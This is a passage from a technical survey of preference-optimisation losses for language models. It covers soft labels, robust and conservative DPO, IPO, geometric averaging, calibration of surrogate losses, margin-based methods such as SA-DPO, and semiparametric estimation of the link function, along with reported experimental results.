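A developer can also keep DPO's logistic loss and change the labels. A soft label q, such as the share of annotators who chose y, is a training target between 0 and 1 that replaces p in DPO's expected loss for a pair. The derivative of that loss with respect to the implied reward gap u is σ(u) − q, so the best gap is log(q/(1 − q)), which is finite unless q is 0 or 1. If training pushes the gap past a finite optimum, the derivative changes sign and further training moves it back.

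The loss is linear in q, so one label of 0.8 gives the same average loss as five separate votes, four for y and one against. A soft label therefore changes the result only if it contains more information than a single vote or is deliberately biased.

### Label smoothing

The simplest way to make soft labels is label smoothing, which deliberately biases the labels by replacing every 1 with 1 − ε and every 0 with ε. Mitchell proposed this for DPO in 2023 as conservative DPO. With ε = 0.1, the target gap for a pair with one label is log 9, or 2.20. In the example with two responses and a uniform reference policy, the trained policy then produces the preferred response 90% of the time with τ = 1 and 55% with τ = 10. A policy trained with standard DPO would produce it every time with either τ.

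Smoothing treats obvious and close choices alike, and more data does not remove its bias. If 80% of annotators prefer y and the developer collects thousands of votes, the smoothed labels average 0.74, so the gap settles at 1.05 instead of the correct 1.39.

### Correcting for a known error rate

Some labels are simply wrong. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that each label flips with the same known probability ε, which is below one half. Their loss for a recorded preference for y_w over y_l is

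[(1 − ε) · L(y_w, y_l) − ε · L(y_l, y_w)] / (1 − 2ε),

where L is the ordinary DPO loss. Conservative DPO adds the two terms, while robust DPO subtracts the second from the first. If we average the robust loss over the possible flips, the terms for the wrong label cancel, leaving exactly the DPO loss on the correct label.

Smoothing moves every target towards an even split. Wrong labels already shift targets that way, and robust DPO reverses this shift. With ε = 0.1, robust DPO in effect replaces a label of 1 with 1.125 and a label of 0 with −0.125. The table gives the best reward gaps for a single pair when 10% of labels are wrong and both methods use ε = 0.1.

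| Method | 80% prefer y, many labels | All prefer y, many labels | One label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.05 | 2.20 | infinite |
| Conservative DPO | 0.81 | 1.52 | 2.20 |
| Robust DPO | 1.39 | infinite | infinite |

Robust DPO recovers the true gap from many labels, but it makes the problem with single labels worse. DPO's gradient on a pair fades as the gap widens, whereas in robust DPO the gradient's weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), or 0.125 for ε = 0.1, so the loss on an isolated pair falls without limit. Chowdhury and colleagues avoid this in their proofs by assuming bounded parameters. Robust DPO also needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as DPO needs when all labels are correct, which is 1.6 times as many for ε = 0.1 and 25 times as many for ε = 0.4.

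In the main test of robust DPO, a GPT-2 model completed film reviews and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. Of the 10,000 training labels, 40% were flipped at random. After 1,000 steps, robust DPO had an average sentiment score of 0.99, the same as DPO trained on correct labels. With the flipped labels, DPO scored 0.88, conservative DPO 0.83 and IPO 0.82. If the smoothing rate was also 40%, conservative DPO's target gap was only 0.08, which may explain why it did worse than DPO.

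These conditions suit robust DPO unusually well. The flips were random, the flip rate was known, and every correct preference was certain, so an infinite gap was the right target. On dialogue data, with ε set to 0.1, the differences were smaller. Robust DPO improved the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model by 51%, compared with 46% for DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

### IPO as a fixed soft label

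*C2-DPO* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that IPO can also be written as training on soft labels. IPO's loss is the squared difference between the implied reward gap and the log-odds of a soft label, which is σ(1/2) = 0.622 for every pair. This fixed label is the uniform target that Rho criticised.

For a single label, IPO therefore has the same target as conservative DPO with 38% smoothing. Their targets stay close even when a pair has many labels. If 80% of annotators prefer y, IPO's best reward gap is 0.30 and the smoothed DPO's is 0.296. A developer can thus get IPO's bounded targets while keeping the logistic loss. The methods differ more in how strongly they correct a reward gap that exceeds the target. At a reward gap of 5, IPO's loss (u − 1/2)² has a slope of 9, while the smoothed logistic loss has a slope of 0.37.

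A developer who knows the vote share q can instead give IPO a target log-ratio gap of (2q − 1)/(2τ). For q = 0.8 the target is 0.3/τ, where 0.3 is the difference in average win rates from the earlier two-response example.

Soft labels, like hard ones, don't prevent the probabilities of both responses from falling during training. Asadi and colleagues therefore add a penalty that keeps the pair's combined log probability near its starting value.

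### Geometric averaging

When each pair has its own soft label, conservative DPO fits near-even pairs as precisely as clear ones. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) argues that this causes unnecessary updates, because a near-even pair gives little reason to change the policy. Its method, geometric DPO, replaces the probability of the preferred response y with the weighted geometric mean π(y)^q · π(y′)^(1−q). It swaps the weights for the other response and treats the reference policy in the same way. The log-ratio gap between the two means is (2q − 1)h, so the loss becomes

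−log σ((2q − 1)τh), with q at least 0.5.

The gradient now contains the factor 2q − 1, which is 0.9 for a 95% preference, 0.1 for a 55% preference and zero for an even split. Near-even pairs therefore have much less influence than in DPO with hard labels.

At the start of training, geometric and conservative DPO give a pair the same weight, q − 1/2. They diverge as the implied reward gap grows. When a pair with q = 0.55 reaches a gap of 2, conservative DPO narrows the gap with a weight of 0.33, while geometric DPO keeps widening it with a weight of 0.045.

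Geometric DPO has no finite target for the gap when the label is above 0.5, so the label only controls how fast the gap grows. In a long enough run, the weaker preference can end up with the larger gap. Suppose we apply the slow gradient descent that Xu and colleagues analysed to two isolated pairs, with τ = 1. When the gap for a 95% pair reaches 2.2, the gap for a 55% pair is 0.5. In a run 100 times as long, the gap is 7.4 for the 95% pair and 22 for the 55% pair.

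The method did well in short runs, which are the kind used in practice. The experiments used PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model, and took soft labels from a larger PaLM 2 model. Most labels in the original datasets were above 0.95, so the researchers built new pairs with more labels in the middle range. The table shows how often each policy's response beat one written by the larger model. Plasma Plan consists of everyday plans, such as the steps for going to see a film.

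| Method | Reddit summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Plasma Plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 16.9% | 86.2% | 75.4% | 83.2% |
| Conservative DPO | 17.2% | 83.3% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Geometric DPO | 19.3% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| IPO | 20.4% | 91.1% | 80.4% | 56.2% |
| IPO with soft targets | 19.7% | 90.2% | 81.9% | 55.2% |
| Geometric IPO | 21.9% | 92.6% | 87.2% | 58.7% |

Geometric averaging raised DPO's win rate by 2 to 3 percentage points on every dataset. The same PaLM 2 model provided the labels and judged the results, so the gains show a better fit to that model's preferences, which may differ from people's.

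Conservative DPO usually did worse than DPO, even though it was the most accurate on average at predicting which of two responses the judge would prefer. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization* attributes this to generating text by always choosing the most likely next token. A policy can have accurate reward gaps and still produce a poor response if the reference policy strongly favours that response. But a smaller τ would also weaken the reference policy's influence, without distorting the implied preference probabilities, so the result is weak evidence against fitting those probabilities accurately.

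### Vote shares

Vote shares are the most direct source of soft labels, but they are noisy. With m votes, the standard error of a share is √(p(1 − p)/m), where p is the true share. If p is 80%, the standard error is 23 percentage points for three votes and 18 for five. Three votes can only produce shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which correspond to reward gaps of minus infinity, −0.69, 0.69 and infinity. The true share of 80% corresponds to a gap of 1.39.

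Adding one imaginary vote for each side keeps the gap finite when a panel is unanimous. Three votes out of three become four out of five, which gives a gap of 1.39, and five out of five become six out of seven, which gives 1.79. For a unanimous panel of m votes, this is label smoothing with ε = 1/(m + 2), so the bias shrinks as m grows.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Judging with Confidence* that most datasets have too few annotators per pair for reliable estimates. They simulated voters by giving Gemini-2.5-Flash randomly chosen personas.

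Li and colleagues used these votes to train AI judges that output a preference probability. With a budget of 50,000 votes, they compared collecting ten votes on each of 5,000 pairs with collecting one vote on each of 50,000 pairs. For a judge based on Gemma-2-9B, the mean squared error against ten-vote shares was 0.097 after training on ten votes per pair and 0.076 after training on one. Part of the difference may come from the training method, because they used supervised learning for the shares and reinforcement learning for the single votes. Still, the result is consistent with single votes on similar pairs working like repeated votes on the same pair.

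### Ratings and reward-model margins

An annotator can also rate how much better one response is. This measures the strength of a preference, which is different from how many people share it. If everyone agrees that y is slightly better, the preference probability is 1 but the rating gap is small. Turning a rating gap into a soft label requires a link function and a choice of units, which reintroduces the assumption about the choice model.

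*Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) puts rating gaps into the loss. One of its methods subtracts a multiple of the rating gap from u inside DPO's logistic loss. With one label per pair, the u that minimizes this loss is still infinite. Another method keeps the DPO loss and adds (u − d)²/(2V), where d is the rating gap and V is the assumed variance of its error. If d and V are both 1, the loss for a single label is lowest at u ≈ 1.23.

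Both methods beat DPO and IPO on average across three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Viano and colleagues prove that rating gaps speed up learning when they are close to the true reward gaps, which nobody observes, and that the methods tolerate some error.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a reward model to predict a distribution over ratings for each response. The distribution can have two peaks when annotators disagree. The preference probability is the chance that a rating drawn for y exceeds one drawn independently for y′. Independent draws ignore which annotator gave which ratings. If half the annotators rate y at 9 and y′ at 8, and the other half rate them at 3 and 2, everyone prefers y, but the computed probability is only 75%.

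An ordinary reward model also provides soft labels, σ(r(y) − r(y′)), which never reach 0 or 1. The ordinal reward paper calls the scores of such models uncalibrated. A source is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies, so that people choose y in 80% of the pairs labelled 0.8. Fisch and colleagues warn that a method relying on reward-model margins first needs a reliable reward model, which has to be learned from the same noisy preferences. They therefore optimise against the worst case in a family of plausible reward models.

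### Probabilities from AI judges

AI judges can label pairs cheaply, but their probabilities depend on how the developer obtains them. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, compared two methods on 490 pairs. The first uses the probabilities of the tokens "A" and "B" when the judge picks a response. The second prompts the judge to state the probability that A is better. He grouped the resulting probabilities by size and compared each group with how often A had the higher stored quality score.

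The average error was 0.27 for token probabilities and 0.12 for stated ones. In the top group, token probabilities averaged 98%, but A won only 61% of the time. A soft label of 0.98 sets a target gap of 3.9, whereas a label of 0.61 would set a gap of 0.45. For stated probabilities, the top group averaged 88% and A won 76% of the time. The geometric-averaging experiments used token probabilities, though from a different model, so their labels may have been overconfident too.

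Li and colleagues found a smaller difference between the two methods. The table gives each method's calibration error, which is the average distance between the predicted frequencies and those observed in votes by Gemini personas.

| Source of the probability | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the judge | 0.118 | 0.185 |
| Token probabilities | 0.129 | 0.210 |
| Share of ten repeated verdicts | 0.140 | 0.217 |
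| Token probabilities, rescaled | 0.083 | 0.153 |
| Judge fine-tuned on single votes | 0.088 | 0.102 |

Asking the judge the same question repeatedly did not help, and raising the number of verdicts from 10 to 30 hardly changed the error. Repeated verdicts measure the randomness of one model, which need not match disagreement among people. Rescaling divides the judge's log-odds by a constant fitted to labelled examples. For Gemma, rescaling gave slightly better calibration than fine-tuning, although the fine-tuned judge's estimates were closer to the vote share on individual pairs.

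Two studies from September 2026 calibrate AI judges to human votes. *OSCAR* fits a slope and an intercept that turn differences between judge-based scores into probabilities of human votes. On held-out prompts from a set of 80, the log loss was about 0.56, compared with 0.69 for always predicting 50%. The scores therefore helped predict the votes but left much of their variation unexplained. *DIAL* reduces the number of human comparisons needed by assuming that people's scores are combinations of a few patterns learned from AI judges. If people care about something outside those patterns, the method can't recover it.

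The same correction may not suit every judge. *Who can we trust?* (2026) tests a version that fits a separate rescaling constant for each judge and each aspect of quality. However, it evaluates the resulting rankings by their correlation with human scores, which does not show whether the probabilities are right.

### Disagreement, hesitation and error

Even an exact vote share can have several causes. If 80% of the labels favour y, four people in five may always prefer y while the fifth always prefers the other response. Everyone may instead be unsure and pick y four times in five, or everyone may prefer y and a fifth of the labels may be mistakes. Conservative DPO, given the label 0.8 instead of a smoothed one, learns a gap of 1.39 in all three cases.

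Asking the same people again would separate stable disagreement, where each person gives the same answer twice, from hesitation or independent mistakes, where only 68% of repeated answers agree. Asking again wouldn't separate hesitation from error, so a developer would need another check, such as a careful review of the pair. A review might catch many of the sources of wrong labels that *RE-PO* lists, such as annotator mistakes, inconsistent instructions, uneven expertise and low effort.

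The distinction matters most for robust DPO. With ε = 0.2 and an observed share of 80%, its corrected target is (0.8 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1, so the gap is infinite. This is correct if the 20% were mistakes, but if they were a real minority, the correction removes their preference and brings back DPO's original failure.

Published estimates of the error rate don't settle which value of ε to use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends flip rates between 0.05 and 0.2 for most real data. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found 20% to 40% noise, but it counts ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation, but this cannot separate minority views from mistakes if the validation labels come from the same annotators. An error rate also doesn't determine how much weight a minority should get.

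### Exact probabilities that no scores can fit

Soft labels cannot fix the mismatch that Wills and colleagues measure. In the earlier cycle, 60% prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c, and 80% prefer c to a. Suppose a developer knows these shares exactly and uses them as soft labels.

With equal weight on the three pairs, the best Bradley–Terry fit predicts that 43% prefer a to b, 43% prefer b to c and 63% prefer c to a. It gets two of the three majorities wrong, although every label was exact. Smoothing the labels would only bring the fitted scores closer together.

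## When minimising a loss gets the preference order right

A policy can favour the right response even if it implies the wrong share of annotators who prefer it. Wills and colleagues measure this with contextual preference accuracy (pair accuracy), the chance that the sign of the implied reward gap matches a randomly drawn annotator's choice, with half credit for a tie. If 80% of annotators prefer y, a policy that favours y scores 80% on that pair and one that favours the other response scores 20%. Here, a policy favours y if the ratio of y's probability to the other response's is higher than under the reference policy, so the other response may still be more likely.

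Gradient descent can't maximise pair accuracy directly, because accuracy changes only when a gap crosses zero and its gradient is zero everywhere else. Training instead minimises a surrogate loss, such as DPO's logistic loss. A surrogate is calibrated if minimising it also minimises the number of wrongly ordered pairs.

### The slope at zero

In *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) worked out when this happens for binary classifiers. A labelled pair fits their setting if the two classes are "the annotator picks y" and "the annotator picks y′". They call a loss f classification-calibrated if, for every preference probability p other than 50%, forcing the gap to be zero or have the wrong sign raises the lowest achievable expected loss. A convex loss has this property exactly when it is differentiable at zero and slopes downwards there.

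We can show that the condition is sufficient using the expected loss p f(u) + (1 − p) f(−u), where u is the gap. Its slope at u = 0 is (2p − 1) f′(0). Since f′(0) is negative, this slope is negative when most annotators prefer y, so a small positive gap gives a lower loss than no gap. The curve is convex, so every negative gap gives a higher loss than no gap. The best gap is therefore positive, and the same argument in reverse covers p below 50%.

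The argument does not depend on a link function, which recovers p from the size of the best gap, because the preference order depends only on the gap's sign. The slope at zero is −1/2 for DPO's loss and −1 for both SLiC's hinge loss and IPO's squared loss, so all three are calibrated, even though the hinge loss implies no link.

Differentiability matters too. Bartlett and colleagues give the example of a convex, decreasing loss equal to e^(−2u) for gaps up to zero and e^(−u) above zero. Its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero. If 60% of annotators prefer y, the expected loss is lowest at a gap of zero, so training leaves the pair tied.

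Calibration constrains the sign of the gap between two responses' scores, but not its size. When one response in a pair is always preferred, DPO's gap is infinite but has the correct sign. Multiplying all scores by 100 would also leave their order unchanged. A calibrated loss can therefore still produce a policy on which the KL penalty has no effect.

### From excess loss to pair accuracy

Training rarely reaches the minimum, so a developer also needs to know how much accuracy a nearly minimal loss can cost. For the logistic loss, Wills and colleagues show that

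shortfall in pair accuracy ≤ √2 · √(excess logistic loss),

where both quantities are measured against the best predictor that can give every pair its own gap. They present this as standard classification theory applied to DPO. The proof has four steps:

1. Let q = σ(u) be the predicted preference probability. The excess loss on a pair equals the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability p and one that does so with probability q.
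2. Pinsker's inequality says that |p − q| is at most the square root of half that divergence.
3. Ordering the pair wrongly costs |2p − 1| in accuracy. In that case p and q lie on opposite sides of 1/2, so the cost is at most 2|p − q|. A tie costs half as much, so the bound covers it too.
4. Combining the steps gives the bound for one pair, and averaging over pairs preserves it because the square root is concave.

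An excess loss of 0.005 therefore lowers accuracy by at most 10 percentage points. The bound is nearly exact when annotators are almost evenly split. If 55% of annotators prefer y and the policy very slightly favours the other response, the excess loss is 0.005 and accuracy on that pair is 10 points lower.

This result doesn't assume Bradley–Terry and holds even when preferences are cyclic. But it guarantees good accuracy only if the excess loss can be made small, which may be impossible when each response has a single score.

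### A wrong order from correct labels

Suppose 60 of 100 annotators rank response a first and the other 40 rank it last. All but one prefer b to c. Then a beats b 60% of the time, a beats c 60% of the time, and b beats c 99% of the time. With a uniform comparison distribution, the average win rates are 0.567 for a, 0.630 for b and 0.303 for c. As shown earlier, DPO and IPO rank responses by average win rate under these conditions, so both put b above a, although most annotators prefer a.

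| Pair | True preference | Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 43% |
| a over c | 60% | 77% |
| b over c | 99% | 82% |

Single scores could represent the right order. Any scores that rank a above b and b above c match all three majorities and give an average accuracy of 73% over the pairs. The scores that minimise the loss give only 66%.

A result in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) helps explain this choice. The paper proves that Bradley–Terry training minimises the average KL divergence between the true and fitted preference probabilities, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the data. Fitting the 99% preference requires a large gap between b and c, and the model fits that preference more closely by putting a and b in the wrong order. The best fit has an excess loss of about 0.097, for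 which the bound of Wills and colleagues allows a shortfall of 44 points. The actual shortfall is 7, so the bound holds but is loose.

A different calibrated loss doesn't solve the problem. With IPO's squared loss, b's reward is 0.063 higher than a's, and with the hinge loss the two rewards are equal.

The example has no majority cycle, but it violates strong stochastic transitivity, which would require at least 99% to prefer a to c. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) proves that when strong stochastic transitivity holds, an option that beats every other at least half the time also has the highest average win rate. The ranking also depends on how evenly comparisons are spread across pairs. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), which uses the link between Bradley–Terry and average win rates to study leaderboards, warns that this link may fail when matchups are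 uneven. In the example, both DPO and IPO would rank a first if a developer collected more than 1.95 times as many labels comparing a with b as on each other pair.

Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010), in *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, studied systems that learn scores from preferences to rank items such as search results. They found that, unless P = NP, minimising most convex losses won't always give the scores with the fewest expected ordering errors, because finding those scores is NP-hard and computers can minimise these losses efficiently.

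They also proved that convex losses on score differences can fail even when the preferences reinforce one another, meaning that a's net wins over c are at least the sum of a's net wins over b and b's net wins over c. One of their constructions is equivalent to 100 labels in which response a beats b in all 25 of their comparisons, b beats c in their only comparison, and a beats c in 50 of 74. The net wins are 25, 1 and 26, so the condition holds. DPO still gives c a reward 2.5 higher than b's, because c sometimes beats a and b never does.

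That inference would be sensible if there were only one label comparing b with c. But Duchi and colleagues treat these proportions as the true frequencies, so b always beats c, and more data in the same proportions would not correct the error.

They propose a loss that is linear in the score differences and penalises large scores. It ranks items by total net wins, which gives the right order whenever preferences reinforce one another. On movie ratings, its average test loss was 0.461, against 0.474 for the hinge and logistic losses. But in the 60/60/99 example, b has more net wins than a, so this loss would also rank b first.

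### A negative theorem for neural networks

Bartlett and colleagues allow the predictor to be any function, but a network can compute only some functions. Mohri and Zhong ask whether a nearly minimal loss within such a restricted set still ensures few ordering errors. They consider a set of scoring networks with three properties:

- For any pair, the set contains networks that rank either response first.
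- One network gives every response a score of zero.
- For every positive ε, however small, there is a pair whose score difference is below ε under every network in the set.

They call the last property equicontinuity and expect it to hold for near-synonymous responses. Suppose a function Γ bounds the excess ordering error in terms of the excess loss, for every network in the set and every distribution of pairs. If Γ is continuous at zero and never decreases, they prove that it is always at least 1. No error rate exceeds 1 anyway, so such a bound guarantees nothing. The proof constructs a bad case:

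1. Choose ε and a pair that no network separates by as much as ε. Let the data consist of this pair alone, with every annotator preferring y′ to y.
2. Some network orders the pair correctly, so the lowest possible error is 0.
3. The zero network ties the two responses. Mohri and Zhong count a tie as ranking y first, so its error is 1.
4. No network has a loss below f(ε), and the zero network's loss is f(0), so its excess loss is at most f(0) − f(ε). For DPO's loss and ε = 0.01, that is about 0.005.
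5. As ε shrinks, the excess loss goes to zero while the error stays at 1, so Γ(0) must be at least 1.

The theorem doesn't depend on how we count ties. Half credit would reduce the zero network's error to 0.5, but the set also contains a network that ranks y strictly above y′, and its error is 1 under any rule for ties. Its score difference is below ε too, so its excess loss is at most f(−ε) − f(ε), which also goes to zero.

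The choice of pair limits the theorem more. A guarantee for every distribution must hold even when the data consists only of the pair that the networks separate least. If such pairs made up 1% of a real dataset, they could add at most one percentage point to the error, and putting near-synonyms in the wrong order may do little harm.

An earlier paper suggests that very close pairs can be rare. In *Ranking with Abstention*, Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) proved a similar negative result and proposed letting the model abstain, for a penalty, on pairs of inputs closer than a threshold. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the loss at a threshold of 0.3 was 8.33% whether the penalty was 0.1 or 0.5 per pair, so almost no pairs can have been that close. Preference data may contain more close pairs, because the same model often writes both responses.

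The theorem also compares each network with the best one in the set, and in the bad case the best one has learned almost nothing either. Both have a DPO loss close to 0.69, the value at a gap of zero. Mohri and Zhong write that reducing the surrogate loss to zero can leave the ranking error arbitrarily high, but this is true only of the excess over the best network's loss, not of the loss itself. The DPO loss is at least 0.69 for each wrongly ordered label, so an average loss of 0.069 means that the policy misorders at most 10% of the labels.

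Finally, equicontinuity requires some limit on the scores. If a network separates a pair by 0.001 and the set also includes versions of it with larger scores, the version scaled up by 1,000 separates the pair by 1. Mohri and Zhong use this scaling to prove that driving DPO's loss to zero gives the right order for a finite dataset with certain, consistent labels, provided the network can order every pair correctly. Their proof lets the score gaps go to infinity, where the KL penalty stops working.

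### Margins

The proposed remedy for the negative result is a margin γ, a minimum gap in reward between any two responses. If every network in the set respects the margin, the excess ordering error under DPO's loss is at most the excess loss divided by γ. With a margin of 2, an excess loss of 0.02 means at most one percentage point of excess ordering error.

A continuous network can't respect such a margin if it prefers y for one prompt and y′ for another. As the prompt changes gradually from one to the other, the score difference has to pass through zero. Mohri and Zhong therefore build the margin into the loss, −log σ(u − γ), which is the form SimPO uses. Their bound then becomes

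excess ordering error ≤ excess loss / f(−γ) + a leftover term.

The leftover term measures how far even the best network falls short of the margin, and it can be large. For the pair in the negative theorem, with ε = 0.01 and γ = 1, it is 0.99, so the new bound is almost as uninformative as the old one. Ordinary disagreement among annotators also makes the term large. If 60% of them prefer y and the network can produce any gap, the term is 0.56, although ordering the pair wrongly would add only 0.2 to the error. These values undercut Mohri and Zhong's description of a margin as both necessary and sufficient for consistency.

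Margins also don't fix the errors that come from single scores. Adding a margin of 1 to DPO's loss still leaves b ranked above a in the 60/60/99 example. Duchi and colleagues had already proved that convex losses can still fail when the margin grows with the strength of the preference.

### SA-DPO

A fixed margin demands the same separation between two near-synonyms as between a good answer and a bad one. Mohri and Zhong propose structure-aware DPO, or SA-DPO, which makes the margin proportional to the difference in meaning between the responses:

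−log σ(u − λΔ(y, y′)).

Here Δ is one minus the cosine similarity of the two responses' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The constant λ scales the margin. In the main experiments, λ was about 3.4, which made the average margin 0.7, the same as SimPO's fixed margin. The guarantee for variable margins applies to a version that divides each pair's loss by f(−λΔ), but the SA-DPO loss leaves out this weight.

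Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on about 7,000 preference pairs and Llama-3-8B on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. Each model was then evaluated on how often it ordered test pairs correctly, with the test pairs split at the median distance in meaning.

| Measure | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, margin reached | 58.0% | 63.0% | 72.3% |
| Qwen, correct order, distinct pairs | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
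| Qwen, correct order, similar pairs | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |
| Llama, correct order, distinct pairs | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Llama, correct order, similar pairs | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Llama, correct order, most ambiguous fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

For Qwen, the share of pairs that reached the margin was 14 percentage points higher with SA-DPO than with DPO, but the share ordered correctly was only about 2 points higher. Mohri and Zhong attribute the higher margin rate partly to smaller margins for similar pairs, so some of the gain may come from an easier target. The improvement in ordering is clearest for Llama on the most ambiguous pairs.

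The Qwen models also wrote responses to 200 prompts. PairRM, a model trained to compare responses, ranked SA-DPO's response above DPO's for 58.5% of the prompts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 52% to 65%, so the result favours SA-DPO but leaves the size of the advantage uncertain.

Another test used 100 pairs of nearly identical responses, for which SA-DPO should require only a small gap. DPO's loss stalled at 0.17, with a gap of about 1.7, while SA-DPO's fell to 0.003, with a gap of about 6.3. SA-DPO therefore separated the synonyms much more than DPO did, although it is meant to separate them less. Mohri and Zhong nevertheless present its result as stable convergence and say that DPO was creating a false preference between synonyms.

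### Large enough gaps and bounded gaps

Adding a margin to the logistic loss makes every target gap larger. If 80% of annotators prefer y, DPO's best gap is 1.39, and a margin of 1 raises it to 2.15. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and τ = 1, the policy then produces y 90% of the time instead of 80%. When a pair has only one label, the best gap is still infinite, so SA-DPO doesn't fix the failure that led Azar and colleagues to IPO, and its margin pushes the policy harder toward an infinite gap. Mohri and Zhong suggest setting the margin as high as stable training allows, but larger margins made over-optimisation worse in the SimPO experiments described earlier.

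IPO has a target reward gap of 1/2 on each label, which is why Mohri and Zhong interpret it as a loss with a built-in margin. But 1/2 is also the largest target, and the average target falls to zero when the labels split evenly, so IPO enforces no minimum gap.

A loss can reward a margin and still have finite targets if it stops falling beyond some gap. Mohri and Zhong favour one such loss, the cubic hinge, max(0, 1 − u)³. With a margin of 1, it reaches zero at a gap of 2 for a pair with one label, and the gap that minimises it for an 80% preference is 0.67. In a test on human-labelled dialogues, also with a margin of 1, the final ranking accuracy was 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for IPO and 99.7% for the cubic hinge. A policy that matches nearly every human label also matches most of the mistaken and minority ones, so this is weak evidence that it follows the majority. The cubic hinge is flat beyond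 a gap of 2, so, like SLiC's loss, it doesn't correct gaps that grow too large.

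## Learning a policy when the link function is unknown

Learning the right policy under a KL penalty requires the correct sizes of reward differences as well as the correct preference order, because the sizes determine how far each probability moves. Assuming the wrong link function can distort these sizes even if the learned reward ranks every pair correctly.

Suppose each of two prompts has two responses, which the reference policy makes equally likely. The better response leads by 1 unit of reward on the first prompt and by 2 on the second. Annotators follow the link

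½σ(4(u − 1.5)) + ½σ(4(u + 1.5)),

where u is the reward difference. It describes people who lean towards one of the two responses by 1.5 units, in either direction with equal chance. The better response then gets 56% of the votes on the first prompt and 94% on the second. DPO converts these shares to log-odds of 0.24 and 2.76, so it treats the second difference as more than 11 times the first, when it is only twice as large.

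If the developer allows an average KL divergence of 0.2 from the reference policy, the best policy gives the better response 72% of the time on the first prompt and 87% on the second. A policy with DPO's gaps, scaled to the same divergence, gives the better response 55% and 91% of the time. Its gain in average reward over the reference policy is 8% smaller.

### Absorbing the scale into the link

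Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, keeps the assumption that each response has a reward but lets the link be any increasing function. He also replaces the fixed penalty strength with a budget. Training maximises average reward, subject to an average KL divergence of at most κ. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The best policy has the usual exponential form, but τ is now whatever value uses up the budget.
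2. The reward difference between two responses is therefore τh, where h is the log-ratio gap of the best policy.
3. If Φ is the true link, the preference probability is Φ(τh).
4. Since Φ is unknown, the developer can treat Ψ(h) = Φ(τh) as a single unknown function. The value of τ only stretches it.

Preferences thus depend on the prompt and the two responses only through h. Econometricians call this a single-index model.

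Doubling every reward doubles the τ that meets the budget and leaves the best policy unchanged, so only the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards matter. After training, the developer multiplies all log-ratios by the constant that makes the average KL divergence on a set of prompts equal κ. This step needs no labels. For a language model, normalising the rescaled probabilities over all possible texts would take too much computation, so Kallus approximates them by mixing the next-token scores of the trained and reference models.

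The budget also prevents large gaps from overriding the penalty altogether, as they can in DPO. But the budget applies to the average over prompts, so a few very large gaps can still use up most of it.

### Why two responses per prompt are not enough

If a developer sees shares of 56% and 94% on the two prompts above but doesn't know the link, they can conclude only that the second gap is larger. Gaps of 1 and 2 fit the data, and so do gaps of 1 and 10.

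Comparisons with a third response supply the missing information because reward gaps add up. Suppose 56% of annotators prefer a to b, 56% prefer b to c, and 94% prefer a to c. The first two reward gaps are equal, and the gap between a and c is their sum. A 94% preference therefore corresponds to twice the reward gap of a 56% preference, whatever the link function.

Kallus bases a proof on this. If a candidate policy fits the preferences perfectly, the true gaps must be an increasing function m of its gaps. Additivity requires m(u + v) = m(u) + m(v), and the only increasing functions that satisfy this are multiples of u. The candidate's gaps are therefore correct up to scale, and the budget sets the scale.

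The proof requires that, for every gap u and every small gap v that a policy can produce, some prompt has three responses separated by u and v, and that the sampling process can produce all three pairs of these responses. The developer doesn't have to label all three pairs for the same prompt, because the network shares parameters across prompts.

### Fitting the link by monotone regression

The first of Kallus's three methods, PSPO, looks for the policy and increasing link that together give the labels the highest likelihood. For a fixed policy, the link is easy to find. PSPO sorts the comparisons by h and, wherever a group has a lower share of wins than the group before it, merges the two and averages them. For example, labels of 0, 1, 0 and 1, in that order, become fitted probabilities of 0, ½, ½ and 1. PSPO then holds the link fixed, updates the policy for several steps, and fits the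 link again.

Yamasaki (2026), in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data*, uses the same alternation to rate players and teams. It never increases the training error, but fitting the scores is generally no longer a convex problem once the link has been refitted, so the method can stop at a poor solution. The fitted link can also be flat at 50%, which means that players with different scores can be treated as tied. Yamasaki regards this as an advantage when the data are too sparse to rank them. In his tests, learning the link could improve predictions and rankings on synthetic data and on football, baseball and tennis results.

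A step-shaped link is a bigger problem for a neural network, because the link's slope is zero almost everywhere and gives the policy no gradient. In his language-model experiment, Kallus smooths the steps and mixes in 5% of the logistic link. He proves that exact PSPO finds the best policy as the data grow, but he does not prove how fast.

### Plugging in an estimated link

OSPO, the second method, estimates the link function by smoothing. For a pair with gap h, it estimates the preference probability as a weighted share of wins among other pairs with similar gaps. It then updates the policy to raise the likelihood of the labels under that estimate.

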